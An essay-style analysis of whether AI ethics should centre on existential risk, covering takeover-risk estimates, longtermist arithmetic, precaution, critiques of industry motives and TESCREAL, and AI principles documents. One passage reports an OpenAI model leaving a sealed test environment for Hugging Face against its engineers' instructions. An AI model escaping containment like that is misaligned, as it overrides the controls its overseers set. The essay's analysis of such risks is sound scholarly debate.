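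The surveys of late 2026 included more questions about policy. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

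### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's account of gradual takeoff had made him one of the calmer voices on the speed of AI progress, but in a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the danger of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said he was speaking as a private citizen.

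Two months earlier, he had spoken only of "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Since then, the leading companies' systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had published its findings about Anthropic. He cited both as reasons for changing his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

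If all of the danger comes from superintelligence, his figures for the full-speed case imply that a superintelligence built within the year would have more than a 30% chance of taking over. This fits his view that no current method has better than even odds of controlling one. His one-in-three chance is more doubtful, because it requires the recent gains to compound quickly, and there is almost no public evidence that they do. His 10% is an informed judgement about where the trend is heading, and it depends much more on the speed of progress than Carlsmith's estimate does.

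Mowshowitz, who shares many of Christiano's fears, calls a loss of control during 2027 "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Something with a 10% chance is also unlikely, so the two disagree less than their wording suggests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that society needs a plan either way.

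Any of these figures is enough to justify the weak form of the existential-stakes framing, which treats catastrophe as one topic among others. AI ethics can hardly ignore an outcome that so many of the people building AI give a 5% or 10% chance. Whether catastrophe should come before other topics depends on what is at stake and what work on it would achieve.

### Counting only the people alive now

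The simplest case for priority counts only people alive today. There are about 8.2 billion of them, so a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year and at that rate would take well over a century to kill as many.

However, the 1% has to be a chance of extinction. Carlsmith's estimate and the AI Impacts question both include permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so multiplying their 5% by the world's population would overstate the expected deaths.

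A large expected loss also doesn't justify spending money to prevent it unless the spending reduces the risk by enough. Suppose that a billion-dollar programme would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. It would save 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,200 each, compared with several thousand dollars per life for the most effective health charities. If the programme reduced the risk by only a hundredth as much, each life would cost about $122,000, and the money would do far more good in malaria prevention. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

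If the effort works even moderately well, this argument supports the middle form of the framing, in which catastrophe is a leading priority. It doesn't support the strong form, because under this argument a death from an AI catastrophe matters exactly as much as the death of a patient whose illness a hospital's software underestimated, so preventing the patient's death matters in its own right.

### Adding the long future

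Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do now. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimates a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years.

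On this view, everyone now alive makes up less than a millionth of the people at stake. Almost any harm that doesn't change humanity's chances of surviving is tiny compared with one that does, and the strong form depends on this premise. Thorstad thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion has already helped move charitable giving from global health towards longtermist causes.

Some philosophers reject the calculation because they think nobody is harmed by never being born. For them, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but deprives no later generations of anything. This is an old dispute in population ethics, and AI has no bearing on it.

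Thorstad's reply, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), doesn't depend on settling it. He lets future lives count in full and asks how many of them a successful effort would save. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of getting through two is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

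*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth 4*v*. If people eliminate this century's risk completely but leave later risks unchanged, each term loses one factor of 1 − *r*, and the total becomes *v*/*r*, or 5*v*. This adds only one century's worth of value, because humanity still faces the same risk in every later century. The gain is the same for any level of risk. At 1%, for example, the value of the future rises from 99*v* to 100*v*.

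This is awkward for the many people who are both pessimists and longtermists. The higher the risk is and stays, the less a given reduction is worth. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth *v* if *r* is 1%, but only a twentieth of *v* if *r* is 20%.

One century of human life is still worth a great deal, so Thorstad's model leaves the argument from the 82 million deaths intact. It removes the astronomical stakes, unless the risk falls sharply after this century. If the risk is 10% now and *s* in every later century, eliminating it now is worth 0.1*v*/*s*:

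| Risk in each later century | Gain from eliminating a 10% risk now |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 century of value |
| 1% | 10 centuries |
| 0.1% | 100 centuries |
| 0.01% | 1,000 centuries |

The risk also has to fall soon. If it stayed at 10% per century for fifty centuries and then dropped to 0.01%, eliminating this century's risk would be worth about 7 centuries instead of 1,000. To expect the billion years in Bostrom's calculation, we would need the risk to be around one in ten million per century.

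Longtermists give several reasons for expecting a safer future. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser and build institutions to match its power. Others expect people to settle other planets, which would protect them from an asteroid or a pandemic, though perhaps not from a hostile machine that could follow them. For many who write about AI, the main reason is superintelligence itself. If its makers got its goals right, it could detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival.

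The longtermist argument relies on the speed premise twice. A rapid gain in capability makes this century dangerous because it could produce a superintelligence with bad goals, and it makes later centuries safe because it could produce one with good goals. These claims are consistent, but someone who doubts the speed premise should expect less danger now and less safety later, both of which reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe.

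To keep the world safe for thousands of centuries, the benevolent machine would need not only intelligence but also enough power to stop every government, company and rival system from causing a catastrophe. This is close to Bostrom's singleton. The reasons for doubting that one machine could seize control of the world also apply to a machine meant to protect it.

### Small chances of enormous stakes

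A longtermist can reply that the safe future needn't be likely. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% in each later century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 10%, eliminating this century's risk is worth about 11 centuries on average. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% case. An even smaller chance will do if the safe future is assumed to last long enough.

Many philosophers think this kind of reasoning goes wrong somewhere. Bostrom illustrates the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Suppose he promises to save 10<sup>20</sup> lives on another world, and the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he will. Handing over the wallet then saves 100 million lives in expectation. If the victim is still reluctant, the mugger can promise more.

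Some philosophers propose ignoring chances below a certain threshold. The threshold is hard to set, and the rule gives bad results when many people apply it. If a million factories each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal accident, someone will probably die.

Takeover risks of 5% or 10% are much larger than this, and people routinely insure their homes against far less likely events. But a decision should be judged by how much it would change the risk, which may be very little. One more researcher might reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. In Bostrom's calculation, even a change of one in a hundred million was worth more than almost anything else. The mugging objection therefore has little force when a government could cut the risk by a whole percentage point, but much more when a student is told that her work on biased hiring software is worthless compared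 with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the future.

The same arithmetic might not favour human survival. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to achieve their vision of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. If the 10<sup>16</sup> lives needn't be human, someone could accept a higher risk to humanity for a better chance of creating many more happy machines. An argument for organising AI ethics around human survival therefore needs a reason, beyond the size of the future, for caring that the survivors are human.

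### Acting without a number

The precautionary principle gives a reason to act against a possible catastrophe without multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies the principle to the environment. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, the principle answers the objection that nobody has data. It would justify, for example, requiring companies to secure their most capable models before anyone has proved that a stolen one could cause a catastrophe.

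Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that these versions rule out every option, because doing nothing is risky too. Halting AI development might prevent an AI takeover, but might also delay a cancer treatment by ten years.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case when three conditions hold: they can't assign reliable probabilities, they would find the worst case on other options unacceptable, and they care little about what they might gain beyond the cautious option. The spread of estimates from 0.01% to 99.9% suggests that AI meets the first condition, and extinction meets the second. The third is doubtful, since someone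 with an incurable disease may care a great deal about faster research. A short delay meets it much better than a permanent ban does.

Security policymakers often think in terms of how much risk they will tolerate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The respondents included former under-secretaries and retired senior officers, so the survey at least shows that the worry has spread well beyond AI researchers.

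Precaution supports the weak form firmly, and the middle form where the measures are a small burden compared with the damage they might prevent. It can't justify ranking a possible catastrophe above certain harms, because it was designed for uncertain ones. If a face recognition system is already causing wrongful arrests, for example, we can justify fixing it without appealing to precaution.

### Whether effort would change the outcome

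Spending money on a high risk makes little sense if nobody can reduce it. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. If they are right, a political agreement to stop developing superintelligence would be worth far more than another research grant.

Christiano's narrower proposal is that companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, if one company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its work and carry on. According to Constantin, he told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fixing the security would take months, possibly up to a year. He admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if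 everyone at the two companies agreed to it.

A broader agreement would need tools that don't exist yet. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their statement is good evidence that people close to the work think something useful can be done, but it is no evidence that rivals would use the tools once they had them.

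Rapid progress makes catastrophe more likely but leaves less time to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slow progress carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a safety programme can remove a tenth of it, while fast progress carries a 20% risk and the same programme can remove only a fiftieth. The programme then cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points in the slow case and only 0.4 in the fast one, even though the fast case is four times as dangerous. A forecast of faster progress therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for every kind of safety work. It favours measures that take effect within months, such as better security, over research that needs a decade to produce results, and it makes gaining time more valuable than either, if anyone can find a way to do it.

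## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Talk of extinction could make people neglect the harms AI is already causing, even if work to prevent extinction is worthwhile. Critics made this argument forcefully in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him with the estimate of more than 10%, which news organisations around the world repeated. Two days after Coxon's announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

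Critics often combine three separate objections. The distraction objection is that talk of extinction takes concern, money, laws or researchers away from present harms. To support it, critics have to show that present harms get less of these than they would without such talk. The industry-interest objection is that the talk helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful and the companies indispensable. Evidence for this would include companies promoting the warnings, profiting from them, or getting weaker rules because of them. The ideological objection is that the talk conveys questionable beliefs about which people and which futures matter. Tracing the origins of the ideas would partly support this, but critics would also have to show that the case for worrying about extinction depends on those beliefs.

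None of these objections would show that the risk is unreal. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Motives matter when someone asks to be believed on trust, as Hubinger did when he gave a number without explaining how he had reached it, but not when anyone can check the argument.

### What the warnings do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction objection on 10,800 people in 2024. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

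One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read five about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the June experiment included all three ratings.

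The headlines about extinction did what their wording would suggest. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. The distraction objection predicts that ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. They mostly didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
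|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *P* value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *P* values because they had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of those would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

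Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it just misses the threshold. If the drop were real, people would be treating present harms as less serious after reading about extinction, as the critics fear. But participants in the larger June experiment answered the same question, and their ratings rose by a small amount that could easily be chance. The only change that clearly passed the threshold was an increase in concern about immediate harms. In June, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

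The experiments can't show how years of coverage affect readers, since each participant read five headlines once. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they didn't have to choose between harms as an editor with limited front-page space does.

Polls are consistent with the view that the public can worry about extinction and present harms at the same time. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would escape human control. Concern remained high in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, discussed in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that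 future AI could threaten human survival.

Fear of extinction does not seem to have crowded out everyday complaints in the autumn of 2026. In November, voters in nearly 40 American towns rejected data centre projects, and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026). However, neither the polls nor the votes can establish what people would have thought without the warnings. The fear may also be shallow. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles asks why a majority that sees destruction as possible carries on as usual.

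### Research, laws and money

Universities, legislators and donors have to choose which AI harms to address first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the institutional form of the objection, which is that talent, money and attention are finite, so a focus on improbable disasters postpones justice for people whom AI is harming now.

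Counts of published research seem to support the critics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers.

But safety could overtake ethics without ethics shrinking. The ten conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and by Silva's counts, the three that specialise in ethics and society went from 138 papers to 459. One of the three didn't meet in 2020, but the other two still more than tripled their papers. Work at the ethics conferences therefore grew slightly faster than the field as a whole. It might have grown faster still without competition from safety, but we can't tell from these counts. The safety category also covers work on interpreting powerful models and protecting them from misuse,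 so its growth doesn't measure interest in extinction.

Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found the two fields almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on a mixture. Their main finding is that the fields seldom work together. About 83% of collaborations stay within one field, and about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between them. This separation is harmful because both fields study problems such as how people can supervise systems they don't understand. But it doesn't show that the growth of either field held back the other. Showing that would require following careers to find out whether students who would once have studied biased hiring software now study deception in language models. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, asserts that money and prestige draw young researchers towards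 superintelligence, which is plausible, but he gives no figures.

Silva's findings about what safety papers cover are more troubling than the growth figures. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none name Black communities. Only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Safety researchers could call this a division of labour, since specialists aren't expected to cover other fields.

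That answer works less well for company policy. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out which findings oblige them to add safeguards. According to Silva, these mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most frameworks require a company to act if it finds that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, but not if it finds that the model gives worse advice to Black customers seeking a mortgage. Silva names NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. Companies can still deal with discrimination under other policies, but the framework determines which tests they must run before a release.

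Laws are harder to interpret, and the two sides sometimes cite the same one. O’Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its most forceful obligations on the developers of very large models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, one of whose authors works at the Future of Life Institute, counts the order as evidence against distraction because it also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Both descriptions are accurate. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

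Concern about future systems added rules to the European Union's AI Act without replacing the law's original subject. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and policing, and legislators later added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the distraction objection implies. That example is now dated, since Silva cites actions by the governors of California and New York in 2025 as signs that policy has moved towards catastrophic risk. No one can observe which laws on discrimination or surveillance would have passed if legislators had never heard of superintelligence.

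The evidence about money is the weakest. O'Sullivan writes that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar, have given significant sums to AI safety. *Examining Popular Arguments* replies that AI ethics organisations have continued to get funding. Neither compares total funding for the two fields over time. Even that comparison might mislead, because money given to AI safety might otherwise have gone somewhere other than AI ethics. If Thorstad is right that the idea of an intelligence explosion drew donations away from global health, malaria patients lost out and AI ethics may have lost no funding.

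Supporters of the middle and strong forms of the existential-stakes framing openly want some of the shift in attention that critics call distraction. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we're all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva). Someone who disagrees with Tegmark disagrees about priorities, and calling his view a distraction assumes that this disagreement is already settled.

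### Who gains from the warnings

Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, is the best-known critic of the industry's motives. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the heads of the leading companies of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty, unreliable products. She thinks they want to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

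A month later, in Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she said she hears a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic amplified this message because they wanted defence contracts and were preparing to sell shares to the public. But she also says they are now using the message as an excuse not to sell shares. The companies' decision about selling shares can't be evidence of their motive if either choice would confirm it.

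In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. He argues that their warnings can still work as salesmanship, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very impressive. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so journalists assume the people who build the technology know best.

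Ball's most concrete example is an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue", a description that makes the company's poor security easier to overlook. Coxon had cited the same incident on CNN as a sign of how extinction might come about. Both readings can be true, since the engineers left the route open and the model used it against their instructions, but only the engineers and OpenAI can be taken to court over it.

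However, many of the people who warn of extinction have nothing to sell. Coxon gave up his job. Ball calls him a junior researcher, but Marcus, who rejects Coxon's prediction, notes that he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares run a nonprofit and want nobody to build superintelligence, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing for it.

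*Examining Popular Arguments* adds that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. It also offers a simpler explanation for why funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's success can explain both the investors' enthusiasm and the growing alarm. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted its staff to spread alarm.

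Companies have also fought rules that the warnings would suggest. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk, which Hinton supported. Newsom vetoed it, citing, among other reasons, the burden on the state's AI companies. The companies' opposition counts heavily against the idea that the industry talks about extinction to get safety rules that suit it. It counts much less against Ball's idea, because a company can enjoy the prestige of making something dangerous and still resist particular restrictions on making it.

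O'Sullivan thinks OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed that saving humanity was never the real priority. The board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. The episode is good evidence that commercial interests can defeat a board whose job was to restrain them. People who fear extinction should be at least as worried by this as their critics are.

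### The TESCREAL critique

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Torres has written widely against. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to improve human beings, and singularitarians expect machines to set off an intelligence explosion.

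Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. In Silva's summary of their argument, the promise of utopia brings the threat of apocalypse, because a technology powerful enough to transform human existence would also be powerful enough to end it. Globaia, which published a guide to their paper, cautions that many people with some connection to these movements don't hold all of these views.

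The critique is therefore aimed mainly at people who are building AGI and applies less directly to people who want to stop them. Gebru and Torres come close to Yudkowsky and Soares on policy, since they urge researchers to give up on building a supposedly all-knowing machine and to work instead on well-defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols.

The historical links are partly real. O'Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence from Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation, through Yudkowsky's circle and Bostrom's 2014 book, to effective altruists with money and government posts. He also concedes that this abstract reasoning clarified questions about control, which later helped more practical work on policy. But the origins of an idea don't determine whether it is true. Hoes and Gilardi's *P* values, for example, descend from the work of Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher,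 committed eugenicists who founded much of modern statistics.

Most of the worry about extinction doesn't depend on the TESCREAL beliefs, which limits the ideological objection. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had barely considered smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, so a commitment to longtermism can hardly explain their estimate. Longtermism also isn't needed to argue for giving extinction risk priority based only on people alive today, but the strong form of the survival framing does need it.

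Silva, drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, also questions who "humanity" includes. When people define a catastrophe as something that happens to everyone, they can end up classifying even lethal harm to one group as mere bias. Hinton once said that machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination. He may be right about the scale of the threat, but a society can't determine from his comparison, or from estimates of extinction risk, how much it should spend on a harm that already falls on only some of its members.

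Of the three objections, the evidence best supports the one about industry interests, in Ball's modest version. AI companies gain authority from the warnings whether or not they intend to, and reports of rogue machines can hide ordinary negligence. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell products. It also counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, while the claim that such talk diverts grants and careers remains mostly untested. The TESCREAL critique is a reason to examine the values behind the strong form of the framing, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

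## How ethics programmes have adopted or rejected the framing

Scientific societies, governments and companies have all had to decide how much of this dispute to include in their AI principles. Few worked through every step of the argument from AI self-improvement to ethical priorities. Most looked for wording that enough people would sign, so their documents are better evidence of what people could agree on than of how likely a catastrophe is.

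### From reassurance to caution

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of leading researchers to consider where their field was heading. In an interim report in August 2009, the panel reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also recommended research on verifying how complex systems behave, and separately considered nearer-term disruption and legal and ethical problems.

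The panel rejected the first step of the survival argument. This was defensible in 2009, when programs still could not reliably name the objects in a photograph. But the panel published little reasoning and no probabilities, so its "low likelihood" could mean anything from one in a million to the 5% that many researchers now give.

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California. Participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Most concern research culture and values such as privacy, liability and sharing the benefits of AI. The last five are about the longer term. One is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since experts don't agree on any. Another is to apply "strict safety and control measures" to systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively. A third is that efforts against catastrophic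 and existential risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact".

The principle on self-improvement applies only if somebody builds a self-improving system, which is why both believers in an intelligence explosion and sceptics could accept it in 2017, and why it became relevant in 2026. The principle on existential risk leaves a lot open, because "expected impact" is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and people disagree enormously about both. Someone who counts only people alive today and puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% gets 820,000 expected deaths, which could justify a modest research programme. Using Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at the same probability gives a trillion, which could justify almost anything. The participants agreed on the formula, which put existential risk on the agenda without settling its priority, so they adopted only the weak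 form of the framing.

### What governments left out

Most ethics guidelines from this period did not discuss survival. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them and grouped their contents under eleven principles, which included transparency, fairness, privacy and dignity but not preventing human extinction.

The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements for AI systems, covering matters such as human oversight, technical safety, privacy and accountability. In one paragraph of a separate list of critical concerns, the experts said that some long-term dangers deserve regular assessment because they are uncertain but could have a very large impact. A footnote gives superintelligence and artificial consciousness as examples that some people take seriously and many others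 consider unrealistic.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, had helped to draft a set of "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe. They included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and the use of AI that people can no longer understand and control. He complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had softened the red lines into "critical concerns" under pressure from industry members. The change was a setback both for people who fear losing control of AI and for people who fear state surveillance.

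UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, deals with discrimination, surveillance, the environment, education and work, and has no provision on superintelligence or human extinction. It comes closest to addressing the long term when it calls for research on how prolonged interaction with AI affects people, especially children. But the member states agreed that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and they declined to fix a definition of AI because the technology would change. A government could therefore apply the rules on human oversight to far more capable systems without rewriting them. The states rejected the survival framing only in the sense that they chose other priorities, since they didn't argue that the long-term danger was unreal.

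### The split of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories objected to a race to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand or reliably control, and warned about propaganda and job losses. They wanted regulators, liability for harm, and watermarks to identify machine-made content.

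The pause letter raised concerns about speed because companies were moving faster than anyone could write safety rules, not because machines were improving themselves. A six-month pause makes sense if the rules are nearly ready, but much less if researchers have no idea what they should be.

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the environmental impact of large language models and the biases they absorb from their training data. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, replied nine days later. They objected to a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and argued that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with automated systems now. They wanted companies to document their training data, disclose when people are looking at synthetic content, and be legally responsible for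 what their products do.

The pause letter's signatories and Gebru and her colleagues all supported watermarks and legal responsibility, so they disagreed less about regulation than their angry exchange suggests. Their main practical disagreement was over what should trigger a restriction. The signatories thought a system's power was reason enough to stop training it, while Gebru and her colleagues thought a much weaker system could deserve stricter rules if a company had built it from stolen work or used it to exploit people.

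In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. The comparison with nuclear war makes the statement a clear case of the middle form.

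The statement contains no argument or demand. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could sign it, and so could someone who dismisses that idea but worries about engineered viruses. Company leaders could easily agree with it because signing didn't require them to change anything. Their signatures are good evidence that worry about extinction had become respectable, but they don't support any particular step of the survival argument.

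### A prohibition, a scientific report and an encyclical

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 was more specific, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by more surprising names, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The accompanying text lists fears ranging from people becoming economically useless and losing their freedom to extinction, so someone could sign out of concern for jobs or civil liberties alone.

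Unlike the pause letter, the 2025 statement sets no time limit and does not restrict ordinary AI. But nobody can test whether a system will be superintelligent before it exists. The prohibition also might not cover a burst of research by 20 million competent AI workers, none better than the best humans, even though they could build the forbidden system.

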